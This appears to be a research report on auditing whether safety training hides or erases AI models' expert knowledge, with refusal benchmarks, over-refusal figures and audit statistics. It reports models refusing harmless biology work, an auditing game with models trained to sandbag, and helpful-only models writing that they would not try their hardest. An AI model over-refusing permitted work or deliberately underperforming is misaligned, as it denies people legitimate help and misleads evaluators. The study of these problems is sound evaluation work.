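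SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports more reassuring results from the BioTIER benchmark, which tested 52 models on 542 prompts written by experts. Of these prompts, 398 were requests for information that models should refuse to give the general public, and 144 were harmless. Almost every model answered almost all the harmless prompts, and even the most cautious model answered 75% of them. Most of the harmless prompts that models refused were close to dangerous topics.

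This seems to conflict with RefusalBench, where Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of harmless requests. The choice of models probably explains part of the difference, since BioTIER's go back to 2022 and include many older and smaller ones. The requests also differ, because RefusalBench asks for working research plans, which a filter is more likely to treat as dangerous than a question about related biology. Over-refusal may therefore be rare for students and common for people who design proteins, in which case a single rate for "biology" would describe neither group well.

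Refusal rates can also change while a model keeps the same name. Over three months, SecureBio saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rise by almost 30% after Google introduced blocks outside the model. Its answers to harmless prompts didn't change. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less strict over the same period. A model's March and June scores may therefore differ because a filter changed, even if nobody retrained the model.

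In a small comparison from September, *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) asked several models how a soap-like plant chemical breaks open human cells. Laboratories use this effect to remove human DNA from a patient's sample before looking for microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered and earned a grade of 75%, and four open-weight models earned between 60% and 85%. The exact grades mean little, because Quick both wrote the question and graded the answers, and one model's grade changed by 25 points when it was set to work harder. But the refusal probably doesn't reflect missing knowledge, since Opus 5 answered the same question well and the notice that Opus 5.5 displays when it flags biology work attributes its stronger safeguards to greater capability.

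### Partial answers

Counting only refusals and answers misses partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0% of the requests in RefusalBench's most dangerous group, fully answered only 16.2%, and partially answered 64.3%. A yes-or-no count would suggest that it helped with all of the 83% it didn't refuse. DeepSeek R1 refused none of the requests but gave partial answers to 36.2%. Half of the 18 leading models in the study had low refusal rates in this group but often gave partial answers.

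A partial answer is harder to interpret than a refusal. The model may be withholding details, as OpenAI's safe-completions approach encourages, or it may lack the knowledge. Among the 540 partial answers those nine models gave to the most dangerous requests, the judges found a safety reason in only 32.4%. The rest could reflect ignorance or unexplained caution.

Partial answers hardly become more common as requests become more dangerous. Among requests that the models didn't refuse outright, about 23% received a partial answer in both the harmless group and the most dangerous one. If caution caused most partial answers, that share should be higher in the dangerous group, so the result suggests that many of them have little to do with safety. The comparison is rough, because the strictest models refuse nearly everything in the dangerous group and so contribute little to its figure.

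RefusalBench and BioTIER can't show whether safety training has made a model lose expert knowledge, because they classify how the model responds without checking whether its answers are correct. SecureBio plans to add grades for quality. Until then, a model could answer every harmless prompt in BioTIER badly and still get a perfect score for helpfulness.

### Why developers accept over-refusal

Developers worry that a few people who ask about biology want to cause mass harm. They often can't distinguish legitimate work from harmful work by its methods. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine means growing the microbe it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. People with bad intentions can also present their work as ordinary research. Anthropic judged that, without its safeguards, the model behind Fable 5 could significantly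 help well-resourced attackers.

The argument for a strict filter rests on the unequal cost of mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is malicious, $H$ the expected harm from answering a malicious request, and $B$ the benefit of answering a legitimate one. Blocking the request is better if

$$pH > (1-p)B$$

If the harm from a malicious request is 100,000 times the benefit of a legitimate one, a developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being malicious. Nearly everyone blocked would then be innocent. Anthropic openly accepts this, and its filters include a safety margin that blocks some requests it considers very likely benign. It also launched Fable 5 with a broad filter rather than delay the model by weeks or months.

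Critics can question the size of $H$. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and even the strictest open-weight model refused fewer than half of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. If an attacker can get nearly the same help elsewhere, blocking a request prevents less harm. Outside experts can also do little to check Anthropic's estimate of the danger. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic has disclosed no independent assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks.

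It is also unclear how much protection the additional refusals provide. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, refusals of requests about harmless proteins more than doubled, while refusals in the most dangerous group were already at 100%. Weidener and colleagues see this as a loss with no gain in safety, but their dangerous requests name the toxin or microbe openly, so they can't show whether the stricter safeguards stop more people who hide what they are doing. In BioSecBench-Refusal, which conceals the hazard, the Opus models refused more red-team tasks than the other models did, but also more routine tasks.

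Permissive models have the opposite problem of refusing too little. Weidener and colleagues also tested 15 requests that openly sought harm, and Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only about 1% of the attempts. These models' knowledge of biology would be much easier for an auditor to measure, but also much easier for others to misuse.

### Access for vetted scientists

Developers increasingly deal with this conflict by checking the user instead of judging each request in isolation. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model available only to approved organisations. OpenAI reviews each organisation's research purpose, oversight and ability to control who uses the model. In return, the model doesn't refuse sophisticated biology questions, and no automatic filter blocks its answers as it writes them. It still refuses malicious requests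 that would help someone build a biological weapon, and OpenAI monitors its use.

OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind-5.5 from GPT-5.5 and gave it additional training on life-science data. On a test of laboratory work, it scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. The 7.4-point gain could come from new knowledge, better use of old knowledge or fewer refusals, so the two scores alone don't show how much knowledge GPT-5.5's refusals conceal.

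The additional training could also hide or damage what GPT-5.5 knew. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all but one of OpenAI's tests of dangerous biological capability. It scored lower on a set of questions about why virology experiments fail, and OpenAI notes that it didn't specifically train the model on virology. The lower score doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 withheld no virology, because GPT-5.5 could have withheld some answers that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gave, while the new training caused GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to miss others.

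Each pair of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models avoids this problem because the two models share the same weights. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved scientists access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that Anthropic describes as more permissive for biology. Those safeguards may still block some requests, so an approved virologist who gets a refusal would still need to check whether it came from a filter.

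## What each kind of test can show

An auditor's access to the model limits what they can find out about missing knowledge. Any auditor can reword a question, but few can switch off a safeguard filter. Comparing a commercial model with its earlier versions usually requires the developer's help, and training the model or reading its internal activity requires access to its weights.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these methods on models whose real abilities the researchers knew. Sandbagging means scoring below one's real ability. In the study, led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform, Cedar on most tests and Oak only on hacking exercises. A second team of three or four auditors had to identify those two models.

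In up to 160 hours without training any model, the auditors classified one of the five correctly. They rightly suspected Oak, but they also suspected all three normal models and wrongly named Cedar as the only one fit for release. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. They caught Cedar and cleared a normal model called Maple, but no longer suspected Oak. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

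The game shows how well auditors can find hidden ability, but not whether they can recognise erased knowledge, because none of the five models was an example of real loss. The researchers had no reliable way to confirm that a model had truly lost an ability, so the rules excluded any normal model whose scores had fallen by more than five points on a test in the game. The researchers had also created the underperformance on purpose and tried to make it hard to spot, so the side effects of ordinary safety training may be easier to find.

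### Asking in different ways

A correct answer is strong evidence that the model still has the fact, if the prompt didn't contain the answer and the model is unlikely to have guessed it. If a model names the enzyme missing in phenylketonuria only after the question is reworded or after it is shown a few solved questions about other diseases, the fact isn't erased. Wrong answers to the first wording suggest that the model couldn't recall the fact from that wording, while refusals suggest that the model withheld the answer or a filter blocked it.

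Repeated failure is much weaker evidence about what a model knows. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a product, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, yet the models could still tell some of the right answers from the wrong ones.

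Researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The researchers then showed it possible answers and asked whether each was correct. It gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 98% probability of being true, so the high score for the right answer is not good evidence that it knew the fact. An auditor who asks a model to confirm a fact should therefore also ask it about plausible wrong answers.

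Even so, asking the models to judge whether an answer was correct distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than measuring how likely they were to produce that answer. This held for all three models and all four kinds of fact.

Test designers can make a recognition test harder to pass by guessing. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, a model has to select every correct statement in a list. With five statements there are 31 possible selections, so a blind guess would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 20% if the model had to pick one. SecureBio gave this test to a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with OpenAI's biology filter off. The model refused nothing, scored 52.0%, and beat every human expert who had taken the test. It scored 53.2% on World-Class Bio, where it had to write its own answers. Because the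 two tests contain different questions, the similar scores don't mean that the model recalls facts as well as it recognises them. To compare the two abilities, an auditor would have to put the same facts into both formats.

Sorting answers into refusals and attempts can also hide knowledge. SecureBio found that on several protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 would say it was refusing and then give much of the solution. On one task it did this in every run and still earned points. Evaluators usually exclude refusals to avoid mistaking them for ignorance, but doing so here would have left that task with no scores. An auditor should grade whatever follows a refusal before excluding the answer.

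Gains from trying many prompts are also hard to interpret. The auditors in the game tried solved examples and sixteen general instructions, some deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses. They expected an underperforming model to improve more than a normal one, but normal models often improved as much or more, and Cedar gained less than two of them. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the auditors couldn't use their trusted comparison model to estimate a normal gain.

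Chance also inflates the score of the best prompt. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly whatever the prompt, the best of sixteen prompts will score about 59%. Oak's 8-point improvement on the hacking exercises, which made the auditors suspect Oak, was no larger than this 9-point gain. Choosing the best prompt on one half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half removes the inflation.

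### Comparing versions of a model

Comparing a model with another version of it can show whether it once knew a fact that it now gets wrong, which prompts alone can't show. What the comparison reveals depends on how the two versions differ.

| Versions compared | Main difference | What a higher score for the first version suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, filters off and filters on | Filters | The filters block some answers |
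| Helpful-only and released, filters off for both | Learned refusals, and any other training that differs | The released model withholds answers, or has lost some if the gap remains on questions it tries to answer |
| Base and helpful-only, each with a prompt that suits it | Post-training other than refusal training | Post-training made some knowledge unreachable or erased it |

When a test compares two models, their filter settings have to match unless the test is of the filters themselves. SecureBio found that the pre-release GPT-5.5 refused fewer dangerous prompts than GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 had its filters on, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about which model was stricter.

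Developers are in the best position to make these comparisons, but they make them for a different purpose. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 at several stages of training, including several helpful-only versions. For each automated test of biological risk, its February 2026 system card reports the highest score that any version reached. This is a sensible way to estimate how dangerous a model could be, but it hides any loss of knowledge in the released model. If a helpful-only version had the highest score, 80%, the card would report 80% whether the released model scored 80% or 50%.

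Newer cards also rely on helpful-only versions without comparing their scores with the released model's. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5 for its expert trials and for tests on known biological weapons. It said in a footnote that it hadn't directly compared that version with the final model, though it expected similar abilities. Several of the biology scores reported for Mythos 5.1 in September again came from an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 does report on both versions in a test of running online influence campaigns. The helpful-only version fell well short of running a campaign by itself. The released model refused the task, so the test doesn't show whether safety training affected its knowledge.

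The closest thing to a published search for losses is a check that Anthropic ran on Opus 4.6. It compared versions saved during training on about 200 dangerous-capability tasks. It flagged a task if even a fairly low score for an earlier version (the 30th percentile of repeated trials) beat a fairly high score for a later one (the 70th percentile). Eight tasks met this condition:

| Tasks flagged | Anthropic's explanation |
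|---|---|
| 3 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Later versions refused, while the helpful-only version answered and scored highly |
| 2 on the same subjects, with very few refusals | Unclear, probably harmless variation in behaviour |
| 2 on AI research | Scores were near the maximum and easy to inflate by cheating |
| 1 on hacking | A quirk that appeared only in shorter contexts |

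Comparison with the helpful-only version shows that three of the falls are clear cases of withholding. The two unexplained falls are the ones to follow up when looking for lost knowledge, because refusals can't account for them and Anthropic had investigated them only briefly. Anthropic designed the check to catch large drops on whole tasks, so it could miss the loss of a few facts.

A model's score can fall between versions because the style of its answers changed. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology task, compared with 0.81 for an older model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewarded. Scores also depend on how willing a model is to answer. In a test of factual knowledge across 41 topics, Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers than Mythos 5 and also more incorrect ones, because it declined to answer less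 often. Judged by correct answers alone, it would have seemed to know more, but subtracting the incorrect ones put it slightly behind, within the margin of error.

Updating the software that runs a test can shift scores by as much as the differences an auditor is looking for. In September, Anthropic updated the software it uses to run the Virology Capabilities Test. With the new software, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic reasonably considers these differences too small to matter for its risk assessment. But a 0.04 fall in a model's virology score after safety training would also be hard to interpret unless the auditor used the same software to test the model several times before the training and several times after.

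Helpful-only versions are an imperfect standard of comparison because they can still hold back. Anthropic had an AI model screen 2,440 records of dangerous-capability tests on Mythos 5, most of them from a helpful-only version doing biology tasks. Researchers then read the nine records it flagged. In two, the helpful-only model had written that it didn't intend to try its hardest at part of a dangerous task. In six others, it considered refusing but then made a proper attempt. These cases were few, and Anthropic believes they hardly affected the results. However, the screening could only detect hesitation that the model wrote down, so it may have missed other cases.

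Removing refusals doesn't guarantee full performance. In the auditing game, versions of Cedar and Oak that had stopped refusing still underperformed. Earlier studies had better results, apparently because they used training material closer to the test. According to the September card, some faults in planning experiments, such as errors of scale, may be worse in the helpful-only version. If the released model matches a weakened helpful-only version, it may still have lost expert knowledge.

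The most serious problem is that the helpful-only version may have had safety training itself. If a developer makes it by taking a safety-trained model and training its refusals away, any facts that safety training erased will be missing from both versions. Their scores would then match, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the training had done no damage. Anthropic describes its helpful-only models as having had these safeguards "trained away", which sounds as if they had safety training first, though the cards don't give the full order of training. A helpful-only version trained separately, without any safety training, avoids this problem, as does a base model or a version saved before safety training.

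### Training briefly on correct examples

An auditor who suspects that a model still knows a fact it fails to give can train it a little and check whether it then gives the fact. This was the most effective method in the auditing game. The auditors trained each model repeatedly on a single correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose sharply on the tests where it had underperformed, which is how the auditors caught it. They ran out of time to try the method on the hacking exercises, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

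Oak's deliberate underperformance lowered its score on those exercises by only 13 points, so about 22 points of that gain must have come from something other than recovery. Cedar's scores also always ended up above its real level. Some normal models improved too. One gained 10 points on GPQA, and the auditors continued to suspect it. The trusted comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tests. Some of these gains may be luck, because the auditors kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test.

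The clearest false recovery was in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). After training on one winning game, most models played almost perfectly. Their opponent always gave the same reply to the same move, so a model could win every game by copying the moves the training had just taught it.

Testing on facts that the training left out prevents this, as in the experiments with invented biographies. It isn't quite enough, because training on some virology questions can improve guesses about others. A control model that never learned the field shows how large that effect is. Let $M$ be the safety-trained model and $M_0$ the control, and let $a$ be the share of unseen questions each answers correctly. If both get the same brief training, the gain that comes from stored knowledge is roughly

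$$R = \big(a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}\big)_{M} - \big(a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}\big)_{M_0}$$

A version of $M$ saved before safety training is also useful, because normal models can improve too. These invented figures show how the three fit together:

| Model | Unseen virology facts, before brief training | After brief training | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety-trained model | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
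| Same model before safety training | 68% | 74% | 6 points |
| Control that never learned virology | 5% | 11% | 6 points |

The control improved by 6 points without any stored virology, perhaps by learning what kind of answer scores well on the test. Subtracting those points from the safety-trained model's gain leaves $R = 24$ points, which must come from knowledge the model already held. None of this knowledge was hidden in the version from before safety training, so the safety training probably hid it. The remaining 4-point gap between 70% and 74% could reflect knowledge that was erased or knowledge that needs more training to return.

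If the safety-trained model had gained only 6 points, like the control, the most likely explanation would be that its knowledge had been erased. But the test's training could instead have been too brief or used the wrong examples. Too much of this training hides the difference between the models, as in Zhou's relearning experiment, so the auditor has to compare them at several points during the training.

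Taylor and colleagues had no such control, and the nearest equivalents are small models trained on filtered data. If a control is generally worse at learning than the audited model, its small gain will make the audited model's gain look more like recovery than it is.

Training on a different subject doesn't make up for the lack of a control. A chemistry solution can't teach a model to hack, and Cedar gained 17 points on the hacking exercises after training on one GPQA solution. But the trusted comparison model gained 10 points on the reasoning tests after training on a single programming example, so a gain in an unrelated subject isn't proof of hidden knowledge either. The test can also miss hidden knowledge. Training Oak on reasoning or programming didn't improve its hacking, which led the auditors to clear it. Similarly, a model that withholds only virology might not improve in virology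 after training on cardiology.

Brief training can show that a model still stores knowledge, but not why that knowledge was missing from its answers, because training can restore both answers the model was withholding and answers it could not retrieve. The model's behaviour before the training is a better guide to the cause. If a filter is left on during the final test, it could also make a full recovery look like a failure.

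### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's hidden states can look for a fact there without having the model generate it. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on those states. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe to classify proposed answers as right or wrong. They used about 2,000 training questions, separate from the test questions, so that the probe couldn't simply memorise the facts being tested. The model could already answer most of the training questions.

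They measured knowledge of a fact by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

For the Volvo B58, the candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Scoring each answer by how likely the model was to produce it put the correct answer first in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

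Averaged over all three models, $K$ was 40% higher with the probe than with the best method based on the models' output. This is a relative increase, like ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

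Some of this may be good guessing. "Volvo Buses" repeats a word from the question, so the hidden states could point to it even in a model that had never learned about the bus. The study didn't test a model that lacked the facts, so it didn't measure how often this happens. Even so, the study's scale makes it hard to believe that these models encode only the facts that appear in their answers.

A probe's success doesn't show that the model can use the information the probe detects. The probe is a separate program that researchers train for one purpose, and they apply it to the model's hidden states only after someone has supplied a possible answer. To reply to an ordinary question, the model has to produce that answer itself, and its later layers may not use the pattern the probe found.

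Gekhman and colleagues measured the difference. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list wherever it was missing, the probe's choices were right 32.0% of the time. Those last 8 points are knowledge that the probe could detect but that sampling from the model didn't produce, so a clinician would not benefit from it.

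A gap of this kind doesn't show that safety training caused it, because Gekhman and colleagues tested each model only after post-training. To find out whether training hid medical facts, an auditor would have to measure $K$ before and after it, using both the probe and the model's own output. If only the output got worse, the facts would be unreachable or withheld. If the probe also ranked answers less accurately, the training might have erased the facts or changed how the model encodes them. Because the encoding might change, each version needs its own probe.

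If a probe fails to find knowledge in a model, that is weak evidence that the knowledge has been erased. For example, probes found little of the knowledge targeted by the RMU unlearning method, yet modest further training can restore much of that kind of knowledge. Most probes can detect only simple patterns, and a fact can be stored in the weights without appearing in the hidden states that an ordinary question produces.

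The auditors in the game used another kind of probe, trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. It gave high readings for Cedar on many tests and was arguably their best method before they could train the models. They didn't trust it enough to act on it, and they had some reason not to. It failed on Oak, and harmless quirks of wording set it off in other models. It also made Maple look suspicious, but only because the auditors had judged what was normal from a small set of conversations. The effect disappeared with a larger, more varied set. Even a perfect probe for dishonesty would miss unreachable and erased facts, because a model that has lost a fact can be wrong without being dishonest.

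Comparing a model's internal features before and after training can reveal a wider range of changes. A sparse autoencoder splits the model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can label by looking at the text that activates them. Anthropic inspected the features whose activity had changed most between several stages of Opus 4.6's post-training. Features related to uncertainty and factual accuracy had become more active in situations that tested the model's honesty about what it didn't know. Such a change could make a model more cautious and lower its exam score without any loss of knowledge. But examining only the largest changes would easily miss the loss of a few facts about a rare disease.

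The labels can mislead too. When the researchers in the auditing game applied this tool to an ordinary Llama model, the label on the most active feature during the tests was about explaining why the model couldn't meet an unethical request. The model hadn't openly refused anything, but an auditor could easily have taken the feature as a sign of withholding.

A more direct approach is to change the model's internal activity and see whether its answers change. Anthropic suppressed patterns associated with refusal in Opus 4.6 and retested it on two sets of questions about laboratory biology. Its scores didn't change significantly. This is some evidence that the model wasn't quietly withholding answers to those questions, though the suppression may have been too weak to stop it from doing so. The test can't show whether knowledge was erased, since suppressing refusal can't bring back a fact that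 is no longer there.

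## Planning an audit field by field

A practical audit starts with the test that takes the least work, which is to question the model in every field before and after each stage of training. The auditor then uses brief training and probes only in fields where the score falls.

### Choosing fields and controls

Biology is too broad to audit as a single field. When the software company LatchBio tested Claude Fable 5.1 on biology tasks, the model refused nearly everything in the therapeutics tests but seldom refused to help with analysis methods, such as writing functions to normalise data. An auditor could divide biochemistry into enzymes, metabolism, toxins and protein structure, then divide each of those by task, such as recalling a fact, interpreting a result or planning an experiment.

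The list also needs control fields, where safety training should change nothing. Testing plant metabolism would show whether damage extends to harmless biochemistry, and testing contract law would show whether the whole model has changed. Weidener and colleagues included requests for bioinformatics scripts in RefusalBench as a control, because they expected a well-calibrated model to almost never refuse them.

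Controls should be about as hard as the field under test, because a model's starting score affects how small a change an auditor can detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured changes in behaviour, such as whether a model seeks more resources than its task needs. The smallest change the test could detect was about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and about 8 to 11 points in a model that did so 63% of the time.

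Before testing, the developer should list the subfields it restricts on purpose, since a refusal there isn't a fault. It should also decide how large a drop in scores would matter, because that determines how many questions the audit needs.

### Writing fresh questions

A model may have seen the questions in public exams during training, so experts should write new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a careful example, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote up laboratory procedures they had used themselves, and altered several steps of any published ones. They wrote three questions about mistakes in each procedure, and other experts reviewed the set.

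TroubleshootingBench is designed to test experience that nobody has published. An audit of lost knowledge should instead use newly worded questions about published facts, because a model can't lose a fact it never had the chance to learn.

Experts should label each question as testing a common or a rare fact, so the auditor can score the two groups separately. Each multi-step question also needs simple recall questions about the facts it relies on. None of this requires dangerous material. For example, a question about how an antidote works tests knowledge close to toxicology without helping anyone poison someone.

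The auditor also needs practice questions for choosing prompts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% of the questions for this and keeping the rest for the final test. With 400 questions, that would leave only about 100, which is too few to detect a modest loss. Writing 40 extra practice questions and keeping all 400 for the final test would be better. The auditor should finalize the questions, answer key and planned analysis before testing any model.

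Some questions contribute little to an audit, and Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend dropping those whose scores are unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on a 12,032-question exam with slightly randomised answers, and its score on 5,604 of the questions never changed. An auditor looking for lost knowledge can drop questions that the earlier model always gets wrong, but should keep the ones it always gets right, because a loss on one of those is the best evidence that training did damage.

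### Running each version

A developer can test the base model, then the model after each later stage of training, and finally the released product. Filters should be off in every run except the last. The grading has to stay the same throughout, but each version should get prompts that suit it.

The auditor should also run each version at least twice, because variation between runs is easy to mistake for lost facts. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on 25,282 questions, with identical settings and no deliberate randomness. The score changed on 1.3% of the questions, and switching hardware changed it on 2.7%. The slightly randomised runs on the large exam each changed about 20%.

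Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a 198-question test can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points between two models if each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. By the same formula, unlimited repeats would lower this only to about 6.6 points. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, so only more questions can reduce it.

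Kaplan found that an unchanged model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so an auditor should run the versions on the same server where possible. The reasoning setting matters even more. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and then asked it new medical questions. It gave harmful advice on 2% of them with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off. The difference was in the model's behaviour, not its knowledge, but reasoning could also hide a loss of direct recall, so an auditor should test with reasoning both on and off.

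### Recording the answers

Graders should mark each answer as correct, partial, wrong or refused, without knowing which version produced it. A reply such as "I don't know" needs its own label, because it may indicate ignorance and isn't a safety refusal. For partial answers, graders should note whether the model gave a safety reason for leaving something out.

If an AI model does the grading, people should check a sample of its marks. Graders should also account for answer length, since shorter answers can lose marks, as Mythos 5's did on a virology task. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 6.9 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant, but its lead fell to 5.5 points after OpenAI adjusted for its longer answers.

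The auditor should save the full reply, the stated reason for stopping and the name of the model that answered. These records matter most when a filter sends questions to a weaker model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 sent about 8% of the tasks in one composite test to Claude Opus 4.8, and Artificial Analysis, which ran the test, included those answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included such answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

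### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. An auditor asks a model 400 biochemistry questions before and after safety training. For simplicity, the model gives no partial answers.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 320 | 248 |
| Wrong | 76 | 72 |
| Refused | 4 | 80 |
| Raw accuracy | 80.0% | 62.0% |
| Answered-item accuracy | 80.8% | 77.5% |

Raw accuracy falls by 18 points, while accuracy on answered questions falls by only 3.3. Even the smaller figure isn't a fair comparison, because the two models answered different sets of questions. The auditor needs to compare the two models' results on each question.

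| Earlier answer | Later correct | Later wrong | Later refused | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 234 | 20 | 66 | 320 |
| Wrong | 12 | 52 | 12 | 76 |
| Refused | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 248 | 72 | 80 | 400 |

Both models answered 318 of the questions. Of these, the earlier model got 254 right and the later one 246, a fall of 2.5 percentage points. The later model lost 20 correct answers and gained 12.

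The table also accounts for the full drop of 72 correct answers. The later model refused 66 questions that the earlier one had answered correctly. It made 8 more errors on the matched items, and it correctly answered 2 questions that the earlier model had refused. The net loss is 66 + 8 − 2 = 72.

McNemar's test shows whether the 8 extra errors could be chance. It ignores the questions where both models scored the same. If training made no difference, each remaining question would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a coin. With $L$ losses and $G$ gains, the test statistic is

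$$\frac{(L-G)^2}{L+G} = \frac{(20-12)^2}{20+12} = 2.0$$

A value at least this large would occur by chance about 16% of the time (p ≈ 0.16), so the result is weak evidence of a loss. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes a correction for whole-number counts, which raises the figure to 22%. Kübler and colleagues prefer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly and count only losses, which gives 11%, still above the usual 5% threshold.

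A result above the threshold doesn't show that the model lost nothing. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a gain of 1.0 point to a loss of 6.0. Kaplan recommends also reporting how large a change the test could have missed, using the narrower 90% interval. Here that interval reaches a loss of 5.4 points, so the audit couldn't rule out a 5-point loss, which the developer might have decided in advance would matter.

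Next, the auditor checks a control field. The model's score there falls from 300 to 296 out of 400, or 1 percentage point. Subtracting this from the 18-point fall in biochemistry leaves 17 points specific to biochemistry, if whatever lowered the control score lowered the biochemistry score equally.

A helpful-only version of the later model then answers the 78 questions that the later model refused but the earlier one had answered. It gets 65 right, compared with 66 for the earlier model. Training away refusals wouldn't teach a model dozens of biochemical facts, so the later model still knew most of the missing answers, and either the model withheld them or a filter blocked them. To find out which, the auditor can ask the later model the 78 questions again with its filters off.

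Some of the 20 losses on matched items may be due to chance, so the auditor should ask both models those questions another ten times and discard the original answers. Including the original answers would favour the earlier model, because it got every question in this group right. If the earlier model then answers a question correctly nine times out of ten and the later model never does, that question is worth testing with hints and brief training.

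### How many questions each field needs

The number of questions depends on the size of the fall an auditor wants to detect, $\delta$, and on the share of questions whose score changes between the two models, $f$. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the number of matched items is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, f}{\delta^2}$$

The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, and 0.84 sets the chance of detection, or power. If 10% of items change, detecting a 5-point fall takes about 310 questions, and a 2-point fall about 1,960. Random changes make a real fall harder to see, so if 20% of items change, both question counts double.

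In the worked example, 32 of the 318 matched items (10%) changed. The audit was therefore large enough to detect a fall of about 5 points, but too small to detect the observed fall of 2.5 points.

Many existing tests are smaller than this. OpenAI tests GPT-5.5 Instant on 350 virology questions and 108 open questions about published laboratory procedures. If 10% of items changed, the virology set could reliably detect a fall of 4.7 points, and the laboratory set a fall of 8.5 points.

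These figures hold only if the questions are independent. Five questions about phenylketonuria aren't independent, because a model that has forgotten the disease will probably miss all five. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage. A test with three times the margin of error needs nine times as many questions for the same precision. Experts should therefore spread their questions over many diseases instead of writing several about each.

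Refusals also increase the number of questions an auditor needs. If the model refuses 20% of the questions in a field, the auditor needs about 390 to end up with 310 matched items. If a filter blocks nearly everything in a field, there may be no matched items until the developer switches it off.

### False alarms across 40 fields

An auditor who tests 40 fields at the 5% threshold should expect two false alarms even if training did no damage in any of them. If the fields are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%. Kaplan saw a similar result when comparing two sets of answers from the same model, for each of 40 model configurations. Two of the 40 comparisons showed an apparent change where none was possible.

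The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of fields, which gives 0.05/40 = 0.00125. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of one or more false alarms across the whole audit to at most 5%.

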